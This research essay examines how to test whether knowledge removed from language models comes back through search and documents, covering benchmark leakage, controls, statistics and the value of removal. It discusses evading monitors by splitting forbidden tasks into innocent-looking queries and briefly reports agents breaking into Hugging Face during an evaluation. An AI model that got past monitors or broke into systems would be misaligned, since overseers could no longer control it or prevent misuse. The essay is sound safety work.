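Only a test on the live web can show what a deployed product would find today, but an agent may also find the test itself, a problem known as search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on public benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%.

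Some benchmarks leak far more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a search agent on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in the worst set, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer. The agent's tentative answers were right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after.

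Wang and colleagues also count it as a leak when an agent finds a question's source article. That makes sense for a test of medical reasoning. In a test of knowledge removal, however, finding the right paper is part of what the tester wants to measure, so only the answer keys need blocking.

Leaked answers will probably help the treated model more than the comparison model. Suppose 10% of the questions leak, and that without the leak the comparison model would answer 60% of these correctly and the treated model 30%. If both models copy the leaked answers, the comparison model's total score rises by 4 points and the treated model's by 7. The gap between them then shrinks by 3 points for a reason unrelated to the removal method. A model that already knows the answers gains little from a leak. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the answers to 60 of 100 medical questions, but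 search raised its score only from 97% to 99%.

WMDP is a public benchmark, so a live-web test that uses it has this problem. Blocking Hugging Face would not solve it, because O'Brien and colleagues print several WMDP-Bio questions with their answers in their paper. Dataset owners sometimes add a marker string so that developers can recognize the data, or require users to register. But Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed, and others re-uploaded without the registration step.

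They recommend combining several filters. One filter excludes pages published after the benchmark, and it lowered scores on two of their three benchmarks. It depends on publication dates, which some pages lack, and it also hides new research that a real user could read.

A tester can screen the questions with a web search before running any agent. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes doing this for 513 MMLU questions. The top five results contained the correct answer for 25.3% of the questions, and both the answer and much of the question's wording for 13.8%. Requiring both is more useful here, because an answer alone may simply come from a relevant page rather than a copy of the question.

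The tester should also check the logs after the run. Wang and colleagues had a language model look for pages that gave away the answer. On one set of questions, it caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms. If a question leaks for either model, the tester should drop it for both so that they are compared on the same questions.

### Controls

The comparison model needs the same prompt, search engine, search limit and reasoning setting as the treated model. In BrowseComp-Plus, switching gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 24.9% to 42.9% and its average number of searches from about 2 to 18. A difference in settings could easily outweigh the effect of removal. Running both models in the agent program with the tools switched off separates the effect of the program from that of the tools. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*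 did this for one model and method.

In another condition, the tester replaces the correct passage with an irrelevant one of similar length from the same field that neither states nor implies the answer. If the treated model's score still rises, the passage may have brought out knowledge left in the weights. If its score falls much more than the comparison model's, the subject's vocabulary may be disrupting the model, as Ling and colleagues found with RMU. The instructions should be the same in every condition, because an instruction to answer from the context, like the one in Peng and colleagues' open-book prompt, could keep a model from using knowledge in its weights even when the context is useless.

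The tester can change the fact in the passage to find out whether a right answer came from the passage or from the weights. In the earlier example, an abstract stated that strain K grew fastest at 31 °C. Suppose the altered abstract gives 25 °C. A model that answers 25 is using the passage, while one that answers 31 is either recalling the true value or guessing. The comparison model may have learned the true value and reasonably give it instead, so failing to follow the altered text does not always mean poor reading.

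O'Brien and colleagues have published a prompt that could serve as a starting point. They used it to have Claude write false training documents by replacing key numbers, technical terms and names with plausible errors. For this control, the prompt should have Claude change only one fact, to a value that is among the answer options.

The most informative control is a model trained only on the retained data, because it has neither the removed knowledge nor any damage from unlearning. An unlearned model that scores below this control with the passage has probably lost some reading ability, while one that scores above it may have kept some of the knowledge. Training the control takes little compute for TOFU's invented authors, but for hazardous knowledge it would normally mean training a language model from scratch.

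Testers can avoid this cost by using the models that O'Brien and colleagues released and suggest using to study unlearning. A tester could unlearn biology from the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as a reference. The reference would only be approximate, because the filters removed a good deal of harmless biology and probably missed some of the hazardous kind.

### Shortcuts in the questions

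O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gives 25%. A treated model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology, and giving it a passage could seem to have little effect on questions it already got right through shortcuts like this.

To find the questions with such shortcuts, they gave three large models only the answer options, without the question. The models still got 50% to 55% right. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, against about 20 expected from independent guessing, and removing these left the 868-question subset. The table gives accuracy on the two groups in percent, with scores for the 868 questions that differ slightly from those on EleutherAI's page:

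| Model | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the removed questions and by only 8.5 on the rest. If the removed questions tested only shortcuts, filtering should have made little difference to them. Some of them probably test knowledge, because a model that knows virology can recognize the one true statement among four options without seeing the question. The 868-question subset is therefore a safer test of whether a model knows the subject, but it may understate how much knowledge a removal method took away. Reporting scores for both groups would show this.

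The 1,076-question subset is for the cloze test, which only works if a question makes sense without its options. O'Brien and colleagues used o3 to find 197 questions that don't, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, and left them out. They did not also remove the 405 shortcut questions, so the two subsets overlap.

Cloze scoring relies on answer probabilities, so it is awkward for an agent that searches and then writes an answer. A tester can instead ask a multiple-choice question and hide the options until the agent has finished searching. The agent then can't put the options into its queries, and its answer is still easy to mark.

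Some questions in a hazardous subject may also be harmless, in which case a model that answers them isn't failing. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, judged unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions against a target range of accuracy. The range represents how often a model following an ideal policy should answer such questions. Suppose one question in six is harmless. A model that answers all of those correctly and guesses on the rest would score

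$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6} \times 0.25 \approx 38\%$$

which is well above chance but exactly what the developer wants. Having specialists label each question before the test would let the tester score the harmless ones separately.

### Questions that need several documents

Most open-book questions so far ask for a single fact stated in a single passage. This favours recovery, because the model only has to copy the answer from the passage. Missing background knowledge should matter more when the model has to work out which documents it needs and how they fit together.

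Suppose one paper reports that strain K grows best at 31 °C, a second gives strain K a new name, and a third uses the new name to report that the strain dies in salty soil. Someone asks whether strain K would survive in warm, salty soil. A model that learned the new name in training can search for it straight away, but one that didn't has to come across the second paper before it can find the third.

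GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when it was given the relevant documents, which suggests that collecting documents is harder than combining them. A removal test should therefore ask the same multi-document questions twice, once with all the documents supplied and once with only a search tool. If the treated model matches the comparison model when given the documents but falls behind when it has to search, it may lack the background knowledge to search well. Similar questions on an unrelated subject would show whether it is worse at searching in general.

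Some questions that seem to need several documents don't need them all. The tester can check by withholding one document at a time. If models still answer correctly, the question did not depend on that document. It also helps to include some questions whose answers no document states, such as diagnosing a mistake in an unpublished laboratory procedure. Browsing helped gpt-oss least on such questions.

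### Scores and logs

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For free text, using a model judge is better than scoring by word overlap. People should mark a sample of answers from every condition to check the judge, since an agent's answers may look quite different from closed-book ones.

The average score can hide very different failures, so the tester should also report how often each model called the search tool, received the right document, gave an empty answer, and refused to answer. These rates are most useful when reported separately for removed and retained topics.

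In AUBench, when Qwen had both memory and search, it gave refusal-like answers such as "no information" to 9.5% of the questions about forgotten authors after unlearning with gradient difference, and to 7.5% after unlearning with KL minimization. For retained authors, both rates were 0.3% or lower. Unlearning could have caused the difference, but so could a search collection with no pages about the forgotten authors.

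Lin and colleagues accepted a run only if its output file had exactly one row for every question, a simple precaution worth copying. Without this check, questions on which the agent crashed could drop out of the average and make the model look better than it was.

### Handling hazardous text

An open-book test on hazardous knowledge needs a collection of documents that contain the answers, and that collection could help an attacker. The WMDP team requires researchers to apply for access to its biology forget set. O'Brien and colleagues published their prompts but blacked out passages related to biological threats.

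A fixed collection like BrowseComp-Plus would be riskier than either, because it identifies the documents that answer each question and the order in which the clues fit together, which on a weapons topic would serve as a study guide. Multi-document questions should therefore use harmless stand-ins, at least in any version the tester plans to publish.

Running the search engine and the judge on the tester's own computers keeps hazardous queries and passages away from outside companies. The logs also need care because they contain whatever the agent retrieved. Han and colleagues released their complete logs so others could check for leaks, but warn that published logs can spread benchmark answers further. Sharing logs only with vetted researchers would allow checking with less risk.

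### How many questions

Suppose the tester wants to know how much of the closed-book gap the outside text closed. With $C$ for the comparison model's accuracy and $T$ for the treated model's, this is

$$D = (C_{\text{closed}} - T_{\text{closed}}) - (C_{\text{open}} - T_{\text{open}})$$

Each of the four accuracies has some sampling error, and the errors add up. For an accuracy near 50% on $n$ questions, the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 / n$. If the four accuracies are independent, the 95% interval on $D$ with 1,000 questions each is

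$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx \pm 0.062$$

or about 6 points either way. A test of this size could not reliably distinguish a gap that shrank from 15 points to 10 from one that stayed the same. Narrowing the interval to 3 points would take more than 4,000 questions. With only 70, the size of SecureBio's "world-class" biology test, the interval would be about 23 points either way. The surviving gap involves only two of the accuracies, so its interval is narrower, at about 4.4 points for 1,000 questions.

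Using the same questions in all four conditions usually helps a great deal, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel out. The tester can calculate $D$ for each question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the comparison model gets a question right with and without the passage, and the treated model gets it right only with the passage, $D$ is $(1 - 0) - (1 - 1) = 1$. An easy question that both models always get right gives 0, as does a hard one that both always get wrong.

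The interval then comes from how much these values vary:

$$\pm 1.96 \, \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_D$ is their standard deviation. For four independent accuracies near 50%, $s_D$ is 1, which gives the same 6 points as before. If the results for any two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, $s_D$ falls to about 0.71 and the interval to 4.4 points. This is as good as doubling the number of questions. The real correlation will vary from test to test, so a small pilot is the best way to estimate $s_D$ before deciding how many questions to write.

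Several questions about the same person or paper provide less information than the same number of questions on different subjects. TOFU's usual 200 forget-set questions, for example, cover only ten authors. If results for the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the formula suggests. The tester can allow for this by averaging $D$ over each author or paper and calculating the interval from those averages. Agents can give different answers on different runs, so each question needs several attempts.

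### A model protocol

1. State what the test is meant to show, which sources of information count, and how large a surviving gap would count as success. Do this before running any model.
2. Obtain a treated model and a matched comparison model. Add a model trained only on retained data if one exists. If the aim is to measure ability, remove refusals from all of them in the same way.
3. Write at least 1,000 harmless stand-in questions from many different papers, including some that need several documents. Have specialists label them, and test them with the options alone and with a web search for leaked answers.
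4. Run every model closed-book, then in the agent program with the tools switched off.
5. Supply the correct passage, first alone and then among distractors. Repeat the test with an irrelevant passage and with an altered fact, and add passages on an unrelated subject to measure reading in general.
6. Give every model the same good search engine and a fixed collection known to contain the answers. Use an ordinary prompt and one that requires a search.
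7. Use the live web only for claims about a product that has it. Block known answer keys, check the logs, and drop leaked questions for every model.
8. Check the judge against human marks. Report tool calls, retrieved evidence, empty answers and refusals alongside accuracy, separately for removed and retained topics.
9. Calculate the surviving gap and the change in the gap question by question, with intervals that allow for several questions from one source.
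10. Publish the prompts, settings, scores and harmless questions, and restrict access to hazardous documents and logs.

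## Does a recovered score make knowledge removal pointless?

Suppose a developer runs a careful open-book test and the treated model, once it can search, does as well as the comparison model. The removal then looks like wasted effort. There is also a more general argument for that verdict, which doesn't depend on any particular test:

1. Assume that removal works perfectly. The weights contain nothing about the dangerous topic, the model is as good as ever at everything else, and neither clever prompts nor further training bring the knowledge back.
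2. The model can still get the knowledge by searching for it, using other tools, or reasoning from what it finds.
3. To close that route, the developer has to train the model not to take it, or monitor the model while it runs.
4. Either safeguard would also stop a model that had the knowledge in its weights. A developer who has one therefore doesn't need removal.

The argument assumes perfect removal, so better data filtering or unlearning can't answer it. Shumailov and colleagues accept part of the argument. They argue that a model can regain removed knowledge from its prompt, so developers need content filtering, which checks the model's inputs and outputs, even after exact unlearning. But they call unlearning an incomplete solution and think it can still be an effective control on the training phase.

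### Is the knowledge there to find?

In the tests that showed recovery, the answer was usually easy to get, and the researchers had picked their subjects with that in mind. O'Brien and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues chose famous people and a famous book series partly because search tools cover them well. These choices are sensible for showing that recovery can happen, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would happen with material that is obscure, scattered, or not written down.

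The closest thing to a test on such material is OpenAI's set of unpublished laboratory procedures, on which a browser barely raised gpt-oss's score. This result covers only one model, but it suggests that models can look up some biology much more easily than the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They report that making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they expect that collecting truly hazardous text would take even more expertise. If so, an attacker can't simply download everything the filter removed. However, they are discussing further training, which takes a great many documents, while a search only has to find the one that answers the question. Hazardous text could be hard to collect in bulk but easy to look up piece by piece, in which case removal would protect better against retraining than against search.

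The other way a model can recover removed knowledge is by reasoning. In a hypothetical example from Shumailov and colleagues, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from a model's training data. A user then describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe from the chemistry it still knows. This should become more realistic as models get better at reasoning. But a model can only work out what follows from information it already has. Measured facts, such as the temperature at which a bacterium grows best, have to come from a document or an experiment, and practical laboratory work depends on many such facts.

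### Looking up a fact and carrying out a task

Recovery may not matter much where the knowledge is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues remark in a footnote that a model probably offers limited extra help to an attacker who can give it a search tool, because the attacker could use the same tool without the model. On this view, removal was least needed in the cases where it fails most completely.

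That reasoning works if the model only supplies facts, but it is much weaker for an agent that reads forty papers, notices that two of them disagree, drafts a plan and helps work out why the third step failed. A person with a search engine could find all forty papers and still be unable to do the rest.

*Activating ASL-3 protections* (May 2025) describes the stricter safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. They narrowly target weapons-related tasks, especially extended, end-to-end work in which the model adds to what people could do without language models, and a single lookup would rarely count as such work.

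Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since reported getting significant uplift from using Anthropic's Fable model as an agent. He and his colleagues spend about an hour writing a detailed plan for the model and set up automatic checks on its work. He could presumably look up any of the programming facts involved, so his experience is a reason to doubt that a model adds little wherever search is available. However, this is one researcher's account, and it concerns machine learning work rather than biology.

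So a low-stakes lookup can turn into high-stakes help over a long task. It doesn't follow that a treated model which has recovered its lookup score can do the long task too. Suppose a task depends on 30 separate facts, and the comparison model gets each one right 99% of the time and the treated model 95%. A surviving gap of four points would look negligible in a test. If every fact has to be right and the errors are independent, though, the chances of getting through the whole task are

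$$0.99^{30} \approx 74\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{30} \approx 21\%$$

Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, which would shrink the difference. They can also learn as they work, so an agent that reads a good review article early may need fewer lookups later. But an agent that doesn't know the field may not recognize its mistakes. Multiple-choice questions with the abstract attached can't show which effect is larger, nor can factual questions such as where Stephen King was born.

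There is therefore good evidence that a model with none of the removed knowledge can still look up single published facts, but the same claim about long tasks is a plausible guess.

### Does one safeguard make another redundant?

The final step of the argument only works if the other safeguards are close to perfect. Let $m$ be the share of harmful attempts that get past the developer's monitoring and refusal training. On those attempts, let $c$ be the success rate with the comparison model and $t$ the success rate with the treated model, both with search. The share of all harmful attempts that removal prevents is then

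$$m\,(c - t)$$

Knowledge removal prevents no successful attempts if the other safeguards stop every attempt, or if the treated model does just as well as the comparison model on those that get through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts get through. If 15 of them would succeed with the comparison model and 10 with the treated one, removal has prevented five successes. The gap that remains between the models in an open-book test estimates $c - t$, where $c$ and $t$ are the comparison and treated models' success rates on the attempts that get through. But that estimate comes from ordinary test questions, and the attempts that slip past a monitor may be quite different.

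Some attempts will probably get past the filters. O'Brien and colleagues think that input classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them, and they argue for several layers of defence, as in other safety-critical fields. Shumailov and colleagues point out that whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, which limits what any filter can catch. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into questions that each look innocent. Even a refusal may reveal which recipe is worth pursuing.

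Splitting a task into innocent-looking questions could get past both layers at once, because those questions lead to innocent-looking searches. The second layer would then add much less protection, and $t$ would be close to $c$ on the attempts that matter.

But removal might also make monitoring easier. A model that lacks the knowledge has to write a query and read a result, both of which a provider that runs the tools can inspect, whereas a model with the knowledge in its weights can state it in one sentence or use it in a plan without ever stating it. Chen and colleagues suggest pairing their training with controls on what the tools may return and with monitors that detect an agent searching for a forbidden target before it answers. They did not measure the effect of either, so it is still unclear whether removal makes monitoring easier in practice.

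Chen and colleagues also came close to testing the redundancy claim. Their second stage trains an agent not to reveal the target even when its tools supply it, which is one of the two safeguards that supposedly make removal unnecessary. But they applied this stage to models that had already been through unlearning, and their main comparisons include no model trained with the second stage alone. If such a model had done as well as the others, that would have been strong evidence that the unlearning was redundant.

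Knowledge removal doesn't seem to interfere with other safeguards. Rathi and Radford found that developers can still align a filtered model on the topic they removed, for example by training it to respond to questions about that topic in a particular way.

If anyone can download a model, the developer can't monitor how it is used. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much either. In their blog post on the project, O'Brien and colleagues describe the usual safety training as trivial to bypass with fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. If someone steals a private model's weights, the developer can't monitor the stolen copy either. In both cases, knowledge removal is one of the few protections that stay with the weights.

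Removing knowledge from an open model makes it harder to misuse, but can't do much more than that on its own. The person running the model also chooses the search tool, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The further training took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of such training can almost certainly run thousands, so the main obstacle is finding good text to train on.

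Agentic training like that of Chen and colleagues would also stay in the weights, but forceful prompts brought back part of what it had suppressed. The argument is therefore only partly correct for open models. The knowledge does remain reachable, but the developer has no better option than removing it.

### What removal costs

A weaker version of the argument still holds: removal could have some benefit, but too little to justify its drawbacks. For a company that keeps its weights private and monitors them well, $m$ may already be tiny, so removal prevents very little, while its drawbacks affect every biologist who uses the model. Narrow filtering may leave the model nearly as capable as before, and broad filtering may remove a great deal of useful science.

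How bad the trade-off is depends on measurements that nobody has published for a frontier model. The filter that Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested at Anthropic did little harm to the model's other abilities, but it left two thirds of the above-chance score in place. O'Brien and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with little apparent harm, although they warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. They replaced the removed documents with harmless science, and a developer who didn't might weaken the model's other abilities more.

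Knowledge removal could become more or less useful as models grow. Larger models might more easily infer the missing knowledge from what they do know. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, although those models were small and the tests measured what they had learned, not what they could find out.

A provider could limit the loss to scientists who need the withheld knowledge by offering two models. Most people would use a model trained on filtered data, while registered scientists would have access to a copy trained further on the withheld text. The provider would then have to secure a second model, and the extra training might have to be long, since the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues resisted such training well.

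### A restricted store for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues mention a cheaper arrangement in another footnote. A provider could train one model on filtered data and keep the sensitive documents in a separate database. The provider would give the model access to the database when it is serving a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher, but not when it is serving an anonymous visitor.

Supplying the removed knowledge through documents, for researchers entitled to use them, only works if the model can understand text about things it never learned. The recovered score in an open-book test, which looks like a failure of removal, shows that it can. Data filtering suits this arrangement well, but circuit breaking and ordinary RMU don't, because models treated with them tend to break down on those documents.

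A database is easier to control than a second model. The provider can correct a document, withdraw a user's access the same day and keep a record of everything the model retrieved. But a database would probably be worse for work that draws on hundreds of papers at once, where knowledge in the weights has a clear advantage over a series of searches.

The arrangement also fails if the anonymous visitor's model can find the restricted documents, such as the vaccine paper, with an ordinary web search, so the provider has to filter search results as well. A trusted user can also copy documents out or lose control of an account. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a possibility but did not build it. Their open-book test supplied one correct abstract at a time, which is very different from letting a model search a large collection of documents.

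### How the aim changes what a score means

So far the question has been whether a recovered score matters for misuse. Developers also remove knowledge for privacy and copyright reasons, and the same score can be a success for one aim and a failure for another. Suppose a treated model answers 80% of the questions on a removed topic. It matters where the answers came from:

| Aim | The user supplied the text | A search found it | The weights still held it |
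|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Usually what the user wants | Acceptable if the demand was only to clear the weights | Failure |
| Copyright | Often legitimate | Depends on whether the duty is to credit the source or to withhold the text | Failure |
| Misuse | Failure if the model adds dangerous help | Failure if the model adds to what a person could do with search alone | Failure if the model adds dangerous help |

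Shumailov and colleagues give the usual formal standard for privacy, which is that the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the person's data. A retrained model could also read a record that someone pasted in, so a tester applying this standard should expect a high open-book score and worry about a low one. It would count against the removal if the model gave the answer after a search had found nothing, as happened with Stephen King's birthplace.

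Removing personal information from a model's weights may not give the person the privacy they want. Someone who wants to keep their address from strangers gains little if the agent can read it on a public page. More unlearning wouldn't help in that case, but taking down the page, removing it from the search results or blocking the address in the output would.

For copyright, how to interpret a recovered score depends on the distinction Chen and colleagues draw between citing a source and meeting a duty not to disclose. Retrieving a passage and crediting its source can still breach that duty. A developer who has promised that certain content will not appear can't stop other companies' search tools from returning it.

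However, the copyright score that Chen and colleagues report is a poor measure of such a breach. Their example is an assistant that reproduces passages from a book, but the score measures how well a model answers questions about the book, and answering "gillyweed" is very different from reprinting the chapter. The MUSE test of word-for-word reproduction, run with search tools, would be more relevant.

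For misuse, it hardly matters where the answer comes from. If the concern is what a model adds, as it is for Anthropic, the tester needs to know what a person could do with a search engine and no model, as well as how the comparison model performs. A treated model could match the comparison model exactly even though neither gives a would-be attacker any useful help. If both help a great deal, removal has failed, and perhaps the developer's other measures have too.

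A fourth reason some developers may want to remove knowledge is to influence how the model itself behaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. O'Brien notes that future models will train on detailed accounts of this incident unless developers filter them out, though he thinks it is unclear how much the accounts would help a misaligned model. He also describes an experiment he worked on with Tice and others (2026), which removed almost all discussion of AI from the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. The removal made the model behave slightly better in a simple test, but adding positive examples worked far better.

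When the removed information is about how the model itself is monitored, no user is trying to extract it, and the concern is whether the model would look for it without being asked. An unprompted search for that information would be a much clearer warning than a recovered score on a test in which the model was told to search.
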